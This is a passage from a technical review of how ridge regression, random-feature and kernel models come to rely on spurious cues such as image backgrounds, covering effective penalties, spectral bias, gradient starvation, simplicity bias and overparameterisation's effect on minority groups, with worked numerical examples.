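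In the worked example with v = 0.25, the loss above the noise level is 0.167 without a penalty. It falls to a minimum of 0.108 near λ = 0.10, where C is 0.14 and still rising. The loss then rises to 0.164 at λ = 0.48, where C peaks. Someone who tunes λ on ordinary test data would choose the value near 0.10 and get a model with substantial weight on the cue.

Proposition 5.3 of the paper states when this happens in general. It combines three statements, each with its own conditions:

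- If n > D, the loss falls as λ rises from zero, and above some value λ_L it only rises.
- If also Σₓₓ = I, then C is never negative, and it rises at least until λ reaches the value λ_C at which τ = √λmin(S).
- If also D/n is at most (λmin(Σ)/4) · min(1, (2λmax(Σ)/v)/(λmax(Σ)/λmin(Σ) + 1)²), then λ_C ≥ λ_L.

Under all three conditions, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies between zero and λ_C, where reliance on the cue still increases with the penalty. In the worked example, C peaks exactly at λ_C.

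The condition on D/n is much stricter than necessary there. With ρ = 0.8, v = 0.25 and D = 800, it requires about 111,000 examples, yet the conclusion already holds with 2,000. But some such condition is necessary. If the noise variance is 5 instead of 0.25, the lowest loss is near λ = 2, well past the peak of C. Strengthening the penalty from 0.48 to 2 in that case lowers both the test loss and C. Accordingly, Bombari and Mondelli say in their lay summary that there is "sometimes" a trade-off.

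The condition Σₓₓ = I matters for the sign of C. A penalty suppresses low-variance core coordinates more than high-variance ones, and the cue's weight compensates for the suppressed signal. Suppose the label depends equally on two core coordinates, and the cue correlates positively with the high-variance one and negatively with the low-variance one. The cue may then receive a negative weight as a substitute for the low-variance coordinate, even though its overall covariance with the label is positive. In that case C is negative.

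The cue lowers the test loss as long as its correlation with the signal holds in the test data. Boats in the test set also tend to have blue backgrounds, so the blue helps make up for a poorly estimated core. In both the Gaussian and the CIFAR-10 experiments, settings with a higher C at a fixed penalty also had a lower test loss.

Comparing ordinary ridge regression with the best ridge model that ignores the cue measures the benefit of using it. If Σ is known, a linear transformation can whiten core and cue together, making all coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. Unlike the added noise in the CIFAR-10 experiment, this truly whitens the inputs. Ridge regression on the transformed inputs shrinks all directions equally, so its mean weights are θ*/(1 + τ) in the original coordinates and C is zero for every penalty. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*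 (2026) reports that whitening has a benefit of this kind for probes. In the worked example, the lowest loss above noise with whitened inputs is 0.133, compared with 0.167 for unpenalised regression and 0.108 for ordinary ridge regression. Using the cue therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement from the best penalty.

Bombari and Mondelli's simulations of linear regression follow the predicted pattern. They vary λ from 0.01 to 100 on the Gaussian data, with the cue's top eigenvalue at 2 and b = 0.5, for both 1,000 and 2,000 examples. As λ increases, C rises from close to zero to a peak and then falls, and the test loss reaches its minimum at a smaller λ than the one where C peaks. For 2,000 examples, the formulas give the lowest loss near λ = 0.11, where C is about 0.24, and the peak of C, about 0.34, near λ = 0.57.

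The same sweep on coloured MNIST digits, again with 1,000 and 2,000 examples, gives curves of the same shape, with C rising until λ is around 10. The paper is inconsistent about the strength of the colour cue. Its appendix sets 1 − ρ² = 0.25, so the colour matches the digit 93 per cent of the time, but a figure caption gives 0.25 as the square root of 1 − ρ², which would mean 98 per cent. In further runs with 1 − ρ² between 0.1 and 0.9, a stronger correlation raises C at every penalty and lowers the ordinary test loss.

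These digits also test the theory outside its assumptions. The pictures are not Gaussian, and with three colour channels they have 2,352 input values, more than the number of training examples, although many pixels are blank in every picture. The colour also occupies the same pixels as the digit, so the input is closer to a sum x + y than to two separate blocks. Bombari and Mondelli note that even the weights θ* can have a nonzero C for such inputs, because any weight on a pixel applies to both its colour and its shape. In their experiment, C still approached zero at small penalties.

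## What extra parameters add

Unpenalised linear regression ignores a correlated cue, on average, when there are more examples than dimensions, but large neural networks behave differently. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer ReLU network with 300 neurons on coloured MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks. The spurious covariance C fell towards zero under a heavy penalty, much as in ridge regression, but remained substantial when there was almost no penalty.

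On CIFAR-10, the first layer of such a network has more than 900,000 weights, but there are only 10,000 training pictures of boats and trucks. The difference might come from the extra parameters, or from the network's nonlinear activation and learned features, which linear regression lacks. The RF model helps to separate these explanations because it has a nonlinear activation, learns no features and can have any width.

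### The equivalence with ridge regression

Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper concerns RF models with many more parameters than examples. At a new input, such a model makes almost the same prediction as linear ridge regression trained on the same examples. If the RF model has penalty λ, the matching linear model has the effective penalty

λ̃ = (μ̃²/μ₁²)(D/n) + Dλ/(μ₁²p)

where μ̃² = μ₂² + μ₃² + … is the sum of the squared Hermite coefficients from degree two up. The first term comes from the nonlinear part of the features. The second is the explicit penalty, converted to the scale of the linear model.

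The theorem assumes that n grows in proportion to D and that p grows faster than n log⁴ n. The activation must be nonlinear and odd (σ(−t) = −σ(t)), with bounded slope and μ₁ ≠ 0. The inputs must have mean zero and the Lipschitz concentration property, but they do not have to be Gaussian, and the labels do not have to be a linear function of them.

The proof has three steps:

1. **Simplify the kernel matrix.** Each entry of K is a sum over p neurons, so for large p it is close to p·Σ μₗ²qˡ, where q is the overlap of the two inputs. Degrees above one matter only where an example is compared with itself, so K/p ≈ μ₁²ZZᵀ/D + μ̃²I.
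2. **Drop the nonlinear part of the new input's features.** It is almost orthogonal to the features of every training example, and the trained parameters are a combination of those features. The output is therefore close to μ₁(Vz)·θ̂.
3. **Drop the nonlinear part of the training features.** The linear features of the new input are almost orthogonal to it. Since VᵀV is close to (p/D)I, the output becomes (μ₁²p/D) zᵀZᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹G.

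Inserting the first approximation into the last expression and cancelling μ₁²p/D gives

f(z) ≈ zᵀZᵀ(ZZᵀ + nλ̃I)⁻¹G

which is the prediction of ridge regression with penalty λ̃.

It may seem odd that a model that fits every label exactly can match one that leaves residuals. The nonlinear features make up the difference. Each training example has a nonlinear part of its own, almost orthogonal to everyone else's, and the model can use it to fit whatever the linear part misses. Using either part lengthens the parameter vector. With the simplified kernel matrix and λ = 0, the minimum-norm solution uses the linear weights β that minimise

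‖G − Zβ‖² + (μ̃²/μ₁²)D‖β‖²

The first term comes from fitting the residuals with the nonlinear parts, and the second comes from the linear weights. Together they form a ridge regression problem with penalty λ̃. The nonlinear parts have almost no effect on predictions for new inputs, so these predictions depend almost entirely on the shrunken linear weights. An unpenalised RF model therefore still relies on the cue, for the same reason that penalised linear regression does.

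### Equal predictions and equal losses

The earlier equivalence results that Bombari and Mondelli cite compare only training and test losses, but models with equal losses can rely on a cue to different degrees. In the two-block example with ρ = 0.8, D = 800, n = 2,000 and noise variance 0.25, adding a penalty of λ = 0.48 to linear regression lowers the test loss above the noise level only from 0.167 to 0.164, but raises C from 0 to 0.20.

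Theorem 2 compares the predictions themselves. The new input must be independent of the training set but can come from a different distribution. It can therefore be a truck pasted onto a boat's background, the kind of input C requires.

As with the ridge formula, the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. One term in the error bound is log^(3/2) d / d^(1/8), with d = D/2. If the unspecified constant is 1, this term is about 7 at d = 400 and stays above 1 until d reaches roughly 10²⁰.

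### The worked example with random features

In the two-block example D/n = 0.4, so an unpenalised RF model has an effective penalty of 0.4 times μ̃²/μ₁². The ridge formulas then give:

| Activation | μ̃²/μ₁² | Effective penalty | C | Test loss above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear regression) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| h₁ + 0.1h₃ | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.157 |
| tanh, rounded | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.119 |
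| Very steep tanh | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.121 |

Bombari and Mondelli round the ratio for tanh, an S-shaped activation, to 0.1. Direct calculation gives about 0.075, which would lower the effective penalty to 0.03 and C to 0.065. With the rounded value, the mean weights are 0.87 on the core and 0.10 on the cue.

The unpenalised tanh model also has a lower test loss than unpenalised linear regression, and its loss is not far from 0.108, the lowest that ridge regression can reach here. Its nonlinear features usefully regularise it, but this regularisation also makes it rely on the cue.

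As nonlinearity increases, reliance (C) peaks at a ratio of about 1.2 (an effective penalty of 0.48), then falls as all the linear weights shrink. With fewer examples than dimensions, an RF model can even have a lower C than linear regression. At n = 400, the minimum-norm linear solution has C = 0.20, the highest value possible in this example. An RF model with a ratio of 0.1 is slightly past the peak, at C = 0.19, although its cue weight is larger relative to its core weight than in the linear solution.

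### Simulations and the two-layer network

Bombari and Mondelli tested the equivalence on Gaussian data with D = 800 and n = 2,000, using 20,000 random features. At λ = 0, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for h₁ + 0.1h₃. They report effective penalties of about 0.05 for tanh and 0.005 for h₁ + 0.1h₃, while their formula gives 0.04 and 0.004. If the data had the same covariance as in their ridge experiments, the formula for C gives about 0.14 and 0.02, consistent with the contrast they found.

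This is a fairly demanding test because the simulations violate two of the theorem's conditions. The polynomial h₁ + 0.1h₃ has unbounded slope, and the 20,000 features, though ten times the number of examples, are far fewer than n log⁴ n, which is about 6.7 million.

As λ grew, C fell towards zero sooner for tanh than for the polynomial. Bombari and Mondelli attribute this to tanh's higher effective penalty. For tanh, μ₁² is about 0.37, compared with 1 for the polynomial, so the same explicit penalty is effectively 2.7 times as large. At these larger values of λ, most of the gap comes from the second term of the formula, not the nonlinear share.

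Random-feature (RF) models also followed the same trends as linear regression in the λ = 1 experiments, which tested the effects of the cue's variance, its correlation with the core feature, and whitening the backgrounds.

The unpenalised tanh model thus keeps a positive C, as the two-layer network does, where linear regression has almost none. The agreement is only qualitative. Theorem 2 does not cover ReLU, because ReLU is not odd, though its coefficients would give a ratio of 0.36 and a C of about 0.16 in the two-block example. The network also trains its first layer, which may increase or reduce its reliance on colour through effects that are absent from the RF model.

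### Width drops out of the formula

When λ = 0 and p far exceeds n, the theorem shows that the RF model is equivalent to ridge regression with a positive penalty of (μ̃²/μ₁²)(D/n). This penalty does not depend on p, so in this regime a model with a billion features has the same C as one with ten million. The penalty explains why the RF model relies on the cue when unpenalised linear regression does not, but the result does not show that models rely more on cues as they keep getting wider.

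Extra parameters make the RF model rely more on the background only if its features are nonlinear. With a linear activation, σ(t) = t, the model computes a linear function of the input however many neurons it has. When n exceeds D and p is at least D, its least-squares fit is exactly that of ordinary linear regression, so the expected value of C is zero and increasing p further does not change it.

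With a fixed positive λ, extra width can reduce reliance, because the second term of λ̃ shrinks as p grows. In the two-block example with λ = 1 and an activation with μ₁ = 1 and μ̃² = 0.1, increasing p from 20,000 to 200,000 lowers the effective penalty from 0.08 to 0.044 and C from 0.12 to 0.086. The effect disappears if λ grows in proportion to p.

More training data lowers the effective penalty, and so does a more nearly linear activation. With 2,000 examples, h₁ + 0.1h₃ has a penalty of 0.004. The rounded tanh model would need 20,000 examples to reach the same penalty, if the formula still holds when n is 25 times D.

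### Two effects of the activation

For a correlated cue, the activation matters at λ = 0 only through the ratio μ̃²/μ₁², so it makes no difference how the weight above degree one is split among degrees. The activations h₁ + h₃ and h₁ + h₇ both have a ratio of 1, so in the two-block example both give an effective penalty of 0.4 and a C of 0.20.

Memorisation of an irrelevant feature also depends on the individual degrees, through the feature alignment that Bombari and Mondelli analysed in 2024. When α = 1/2 and n is between D and D², far from both limits, the estimated alignment is α³ = 0.125 for h₁ + h₃ and α⁷ = 0.008 for h₁ + h₇. Moving the nonlinear weight from degree three to degree seven would cut the memorised share by a factor of 16 without changing reliance on a correlated cue.

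The difference comes from the test inputs. C uses a fresh background, whereas M, the measure of memorisation, uses one from the training set. The test input for M is therefore not independent of the training set, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it.

### Narrower models and larger samples

Bombari and Mondelli assume an odd activation for convenience, and expect the result to extend to others. An odd activation removes the degree-two term, which is harder to control than the higher-degree terms. For n examples, the squared entries of the degree-two part of K/p sum to about n²/D², which does not vanish when n is proportional to D. The corresponding sum for degree three is about n²/D³, which vanishes in the same regime as D grows.

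The other assumptions are more restrictive. Theorem 2 doesn't cover widths comparable to n, and it describes a regime in which the model learns only a linear function of the input. If the label also depends on products of pixels, that part acts as noise. The model also can't use nonlinear cues, such as whether two background pixels agree.

More recent work extends the theory through deterministic equivalents, which are non-random formulas that closely approximate a random quantity such as the test error. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, let the number of features p and the sample size n grow as any powers of the input dimension. When p grows faster than n, the sample size limits performance, and the test error equals that of an infinitely wide model. When n grows faster, the width limits performance, and the error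 equals what the model would have with unlimited data. The double-descent peak lies between these cases, at p = n.

A limited width also acts as a penalty. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a model with p random features has the error of ridge regression on the full feature space, with a penalty that solves

tr(Ψ(Ψ + νI)⁻¹) = p

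where Ψ is the covariance of the full features and ν the penalty. For an unpenalised model with fewer examples than features, n replaces p on the right-hand side. Applying these equations to the two-block example, with a ratio of 0.1 and 2,000 examples, gives the average C at each width:

| Random features p | C |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 |
| 20,000 | 0.08 |

On this calculation, reliance falls as the model widens up to p = n and then stays constant. The test loss peaks at p = n and changes with p on both sides, whereas the average C has no peak. The calculation would also explain why 20,000 features were enough in Bombari and Mondelli's simulations, but it assumes that the nonlinear features behave like Gaussian variables with the same covariance. The 2026 paper likewise proves its theorems for the deterministic equivalent and assumes, with support from simulations,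 that they carry over to the random model.

A proof for C would need more than a formula for the test error. C is a linear function of the trained parameters, a·θ̂, where a lists the covariance between each feature, computed on the doctored input, and the label. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) shows that, when p/n stays bounded, such functions have fluctuations of order at most ‖a‖/(λ^(3/2)√n), and the average parameters are within order 1/(λ⁴√n) of their predicted value. Both bounds grow without limit as λ goes to zero, so they do not settle the unpenalised case. At n = 2,000, the second is below 1 only for λ above about 0.39, if its constant is 1.

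Other results relax the requirement that n and p be very large. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes asymptotic equivalents, which hold as n and p grow in a fixed ratio, from dimension-free ones, which bound the error at a given n and p. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) proves a dimension-free formula for the test error that depends only on the eigenvalues of the feature map. The formula allows infinitely many feature dimensions, under a concentration condition. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) does the same for infinitely wide models, without requiring the largest and smallest eigenvalues to stay within a fixed ratio. This result would suit photographs better than the ridge theorem behind the formula for C, which requires the eigenvalues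 of Σ to stay between fixed limits. Calculating C would require a version of these results for predictions.

With n of order D², an RF model can begin to learn products of pixels, so it could use some cues that linear regression cannot detect. Only degrees above two would then act purely as a penalty. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) finds that the Gaussian approximation can fail for random features at this scale, and repairs it by adding non-Gaussian components. That paper assumes independent input coordinates, and Hu and colleagues assume inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Neither setting allows a background to correlate with the object, so extending the theory of correlated cues to larger samples would also require a more general input distribution.

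## Which feature a kernel model learns first

A model that ends up ignoring a cue may still rely on it halfway through training. When the kernel is fixed, there is a formula for the model throughout training, so one can calculate its reliance on the cue at any point, including the end.

### A separate rate for each direction

Suppose gradient descent with very small steps minimises half the mean squared error, starting from an output of zero. Let the time t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The list f of outputs on the n training examples then changes at the rate

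df/dt = (1/n) K(G − f)

In RF and NTK models, the kernel matrix K stays fixed during training, so training proceeds independently along each eigenvector of K/n. By time t, the model has fitted a share 1 − e^(−st) of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s. It therefore fits directions with larger eigenvalues faster, which is known as spectral bias.

The table below gives the shares for eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. The last two columns show the shares that ridge regression keeps with λ = 1/t.

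| Time t | Fitted, s = 1 | Fitted, s = 0.1 | Ridge, s = 1 | Ridge, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 86% | 18% | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% | 83% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 91% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 95% | 97% | 75% |

The model fits 95 per cent of the first direction by t = 3 but needs until t = 30 for the second.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that spectral bias is a preference for the main directions of variation in the data. Some accounts describe it instead as a preference for low frequencies, meaning functions that vary slowly, but the paper constructs inputs for which a network learns a chosen band of frequencies before the lower ones.

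An eigendirection is rarely a pure cue or a pure core feature. In the two-block example with ρ = 0.8, the sum of core and cue has eigenvalue 1.8 and their difference has eigenvalue 0.2. With unlimited data, training for time t gives

cue weight = (e^(−0.2t) − e^(−1.8t))/2

and C is 0.8 times this. The model first learns the sum, which uses core and cue alike, and only later the difference, which tells it to drop the cue. C rises from zero to 0.27 at t ≈ 1.4, then falls to 0.05 by t = 10 and below 0.01 by t = 20.

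*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) calculates the eigenvalues for a linear network when the data form clusters, such as boats on water and boats on land. If the cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles, the direction of a cluster that contains a share π of the data has eigenvalue V + π, where V is the average variance within clusters. With V = 0.05, the model learns the direction of a cluster with 45 per cent of the data five times as fast as that of a cluster with 5 per cent.

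Part of this imbalance remains after training. In the same example, the final weights on the two directions are π/(V + π), or 0.9 and 0.5. If V were zero, both weights would be 1, regardless of which direction the model learned first.

Lim and colleagues point out that when the centres differ in length, a cluster with a smaller eigenvalue can end up with a larger final weight, because a short centre lowers the eigenvalue but can raise the weight. This mismatch does not occur if one measures influence by the output at the cluster's centre. For a centre of length m, this output is πm²/(V + πm²), which always rises with the eigenvalue.

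Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, on Waterbirds (water and land birds against water and land backgrounds) and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The kernel's top directions matched the shortcut labels better than the true ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose the shortcut labels using the network's predictions on the test set. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels made the top directions of a two-layer network's kernel match the patch label more closely.

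### Stopping early as a penalty

Stopping training at time t and adding a ridge penalty of λ = 1/t both shrink low-variance directions most. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge weights, for any features. When both methods are tuned optimally and the true weights are random with no preferred direction, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

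Early stopping and ridge regression are still not identical. Ali and colleagues show that stopping at time t amounts to a penalty of s/(e^(st) − 1) along a direction with eigenvalue s. At t = 10, this penalty is 0.00005 for s = 1 and 0.058 for s = 0.1, whereas ridge regression applies 0.1 to both.

This difference matters for a correlated cue. In the two-block example with unlimited data, C reaches 0.27 during training but never exceeds 0.20 under any ridge penalty. According to *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* (2026), Tibshirani noted that the ridge solution is the average of the early-stopped solutions over an exponentially distributed stopping time, with mean 1/λ in this notation. Since C is linear in the weights, its ridge value is the same average of its values along the training path, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

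People often stop training early to avoid fitting wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, calculate when this helps a kernel model. They use Farné and colleagues' mixture of random and rule-based labels, with n proportional to D. Whether stopping early helps depends on μ̃²/μ₁², the ratio that also sets the effective penalty of an RF model. Below a critical ratio, it helps because test error reaches its minimum before the model interpolates. Above that ratio, test error keeps falling until training ends, but the final model is over-regularised. At the critical ratio, training to interpolation gives the lowest test error of any kernel and stopping time they consider.

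Their formulas give a critical ratio of about 1.45 when 20 per cent of the labels are random. The ratio for tanh is about 0.1, so a tanh model would benefit from stopping early. Similarly, for linear regression, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that stopping early brings no benefit once an explicit ridge penalty is strong enough.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not include a correlated cue in their data. If they did, a model stopped at its lowest ordinary test error could still rely on the cue, as the model with the best ridge penalty does in the two-block example.

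### Gradient starvation

Under squared loss, fitting one eigendirection does not slow down another. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy instead, which for labels of ±1 is log(1 + e^(−gf)) per example, where gf is the margin, the output multiplied by the label. Each example's gradient is then scaled by 1/(1 + e^(gf)), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If the blue background alone gives a boat picture a margin of 5, the model learns about the boat's outline from that picture about 75 times more slowly than it did at the start, when the margin was zero.

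*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Later work also uses the term for other effects. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies it to a gap between eigenvalues under a quadratic loss, where the weak direction is learned slowly from the start and the strong direction does not slow it further.

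Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analyse the cross-entropy version for NTK models with a small ridge penalty λ. They multiply each row of the feature matrix Φ by its label and take the singular value decomposition USVᵀ. They call each column of V a feature and its singular value the feature's strength. The square of the strength is an eigenvalue of K. The model's response z to a feature is the sum of the margins weighted by the matching column of U. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the model's final response to feature 2.

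Their main theorem covers two features and two examples. Each feature belongs mostly to one example, but a small coupling δ links it to the other:

U = [ √(1 − δ²), −δ ; δ, √(1 − δ²) ]

If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, learning it reduces how much the model learns of feature 2. Strengthening feature 1 raises the margin on both examples, which shrinks the second example's contribution to the gradient that would strengthen feature 2.

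The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be small. With λ = 1, δ = 0.1 and a squared strength of 10 for feature 2, raising the squared strength of feature 1 from 20 to 100 lowers the response to feature 2 only from 1.46 to 1.41. The theorem also describes the end of training under a penalty, so it does not strictly show which feature the model learns first.

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalises the model's squared outputs instead of its squared parameters. They tested it on a version of coloured MNIST in which the model must separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one half of the training data and 80 per cent in the other, but 10 per cent in the test data.

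| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Spectral decoupling did not stop the network from learning the colour. On blank images that kept only the colour, both methods were right 9.4 per cent of the time. The decoupled network had also learned the shapes and was less confident about colour, so the shapes could outweigh the colour. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, as is usual for this task, so the result shows what the method can do when someone already knows how the colour cue will change.

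If an RF or NTK model has enough parameters to interpolate, the loss with the spectral decoupling penalty is lowest when every training example has the same margin c. Gradient descent from zero then converges to c times the minimum-norm solution for squared loss, which predicts the same classes as that solution. Spectral decoupling therefore removes the starvation caused by cross-entropy but keeps any reliance on the cue that squared loss produces. Lim and colleagues prove that in linear networks with a very strong output penalty, the decision boundary approaches the one from squared loss, which still favours the shortcut.

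### Predictive features and available ones

In the coloured digits, colour is easier to learn than shape and also more predictive, since it matches about 85 per cent of the training labels and shape can match only 75 per cent. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the network favours colour because it is easier to learn or because it is more predictive. Katherine Hermann and colleagues vary ease of learning and predictiveness separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

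Each example has a core number and a shortcut number. A number's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the class. Multiplying a number by a constant before embedding it in a 100-dimensional input makes it more available without adding information about the class. The experiments measure how much more a trained network relies on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier does, on a scale from −1 to 1.

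When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was the worse predictor, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures of a circle and a square also relied on the larger shape, even when its colour was the weaker predictor. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds on misleading backgrounds.

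To explain why the bias is stronger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones, Hermann and colleagues analyse the kernels of two-layer networks. They assume that each class is concentrated almost at a point, and they replace the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. They then stretch one feature and compute the alignment between the function learned before and after, a normalised overlap that equals 1 if the two differ only in scale. For a linear network, stretching either feature has no effect. For a ReLU network, the effects of the two features first differ in the ninth derivative, and the difference has the sign of

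a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is the amplification of a feature and μ is half the distance between its class averages. A ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. If the core has a predictivity of 0.9 (μ = 1.28) and the shortcut 0.85 (μ = 1.04), the shortcut should win once it is amplified more than 1.24 times as much as the core.

The experiments that compared networks of different depths and activations used ratios of 64 and 32. The theory only weakly explains their results, since by its formulas, doubling one of two equal features lowers the alignment by only about 0.0000002. The linear result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the learned linear function already weights each number by a²μ and so favours the amplified feature. Stretching a feature only multiplies this function by a constant, which the normalisation removes. Linear networks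 more likely show little bias because unpenalised linear models, given enough data and training, undo any rescaling of their inputs.

### When notions of an easy feature disagree

One measure of a feature's simplicity is the polynomial degree of the boundary it needs. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) instead counts the linear pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In its experiments, networks relied entirely on the simplest feature even when several other, more complex features also predicted the label perfectly.

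Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, call a model simple if its output depends on only a few input directions even though the others would be enough to classify well. In their theorem for the NTK regime, the first input coordinate is m for one class and −m for the other. Every other coordinate is randomly 1 or −1 for the first class and 0 for the second, so each also determines the label, but no single threshold on it separates the classes. If m is at least 7 but small compared with √D, and D is large, the maximum-margin NTK classifier uses only the first coordinate. That coordinate is also at least seven times as large as any other, so the theorem does not separate the effect of its simple boundary from the effect of its size.

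Morwani and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained a small network, initialised as in the NTK regime, on 2,048 features from a pretrained model. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell only from 90.5 to 89.7 per cent when they kept six directions of each input and took the rest from a different picture. On Imagenette, a ten-class photograph collection, keeping 15 directions lowered accuracy from 80.0 to 68.3 per cent. They searched for the directions that best preserved the answers, so these results show that such directions exist, but not that they match a feature a person would recognise.

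The strongest, most available and simplest features can be different ones. Suppose one pixel is 0.1 for boats and −0.1 for trucks, while a second is 3 or −3 at random for boats and 0 for trucks. The first is simpler because a single threshold separates the two classes. The second is 30 times as large in magnitude for boats but harder to decode, and the definition of availability doesn't specify how to weigh size against ease of decoding.

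A feature's strength depends on the kernel. A linear kernel can use only the first pixel, because the second has the same average for both classes. The kernel q + q², where q is the inner product of two inputs, also includes the square of the second pixel, which is 9 for boats and 0 for trucks. This square has a variance of 20.25, compared with 0.01 for the first pixel. With an intercept and plenty of data, the minimum-norm solution uses the two features in proportion to their variances, so the second pixel accounts for 99.95 per cent of the difference in output between boats and trucks. Reversing the sign of the first pixel, the simpler of the two, would hardly change the output.

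## Minority groups that break the correlation

When a cue correlates with the label, a few training examples usually contradict it, such as boats photographed on dry land. These form the minority groups, and the examples that agree with the cue form the majority. Minority examples push training towards the core feature, but a model with enough parameters can memorise them and keep relying on the cue. Since Shiori Sagawa, Aditi Raghunathan, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang published *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* in 2020, researchers have debated whether extra parameters therefore harm performance on minority groups.

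### Larger models and the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues used two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the smallest group was waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the spurious feature, and the smallest group was blond men. They upweighted the smaller groups by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all four groups in each dataset counted equally in training.

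The Waterbirds model was a logistic regression trained on up to 10,000 random ReLU features of the output of a pretrained network with fixed weights. This is the RF model with cross-entropy instead of squared loss. Worst-group error was lowest with 90 features, when the model still misclassified 17.7 per cent of the training examples in its worst group. The CelebA model was a convolutional network, trained at different widths.

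They also made a synthetic data set of 3,000 examples, 90 per cent of which agreed with the cue. Each example had 100 core and 100 spurious coordinates, and the noise in the core coordinates had 100 times the variance of the noise in the spurious ones. The table shows worst-group test error.

| Data | Upweighted, best small model | Upweighted, zero training error | Not upweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
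| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% at every size |
| CelebA | 25.6% | rises above 60% | above 50% at every size |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | above 48% at every size |

Without upweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. Upweighting greatly reduced it in small models but gave little or no benefit in large ones. Average error fell with size in both cases. The best unweighted models had average errors of 4.2 per cent on Waterbirds and 4.6 per cent on CelebA, so choosing models by average error would have favoured ones that misclassified about half of the worst group.

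In the synthetic data, replacing the spurious coordinates with pure noise removed the harm. The lowest worst-group error then came from an overparameterised model.

### Why memorising the exceptions can be cheaper

To explain these results, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with three kinds of input. The core feature x is the label g plus noise of variance σₓ². The spurious feature y is g for the majority and −g for the minority, plus noise of variance σᵧ². The remaining N inputs are pure noise with total variance ν. When N is very large, the noise inputs of different examples are almost orthogonal, so the classifier can use them to change its output on one training example while hardly affecting the others.

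Among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, training selects the one with the smallest norm. Sagawa and colleagues compare two ways of reaching that margin:

- A classifier can use the cue and memorise the minority. Its squared norm is at most a constant plus a multiple of n₋/ν, where n₋ is the number of minority examples.
- A classifier can use the core feature and memorise every example whose core is too noisy. Its squared norm is at least a multiple of n/ν, because a fixed share of all n examples needs memorising.

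If the minority is small enough, the first classifier has the smaller norm.

By a rough calculation, the best cue-only classifier has a smaller norm than the best core-only classifier when the minority share q is below about 13 per cent. Suppose the cue has no noise, σₓ² = 1, and n/ν is so large that the weights on x and y add almost nothing to the norm. Raising one example's margin by s adds s²/ν to the squared norm. The best cue-only classifier has weight 1 − 2q on the cue and adds an average of 4q(1 − q)/ν per example, compared with about 0.46/ν for the best core-only classifier.

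The synthetic data set, in which q is 10 per cent, falls just inside this range, because averaging its 100 core coordinates leaves a noise variance of 1. Halving the standard deviation of the core noise would lower the threshold to about 2 per cent. The actual solution can mix the two features, so these thresholds show only when a solution using one feature alone would have a smaller norm than a solution using the other alone.

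The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues considers all separating classifiers, including mixtures. Let n₊ be the number of majority examples, and suppose that

- the minority makes up at most 1/2001 of the data and has at least 100 examples;
- σₓ² ≥ 1 and σᵧ² ≤ 1/(16 log(100n₊));
- ν ≤ n₊/600².

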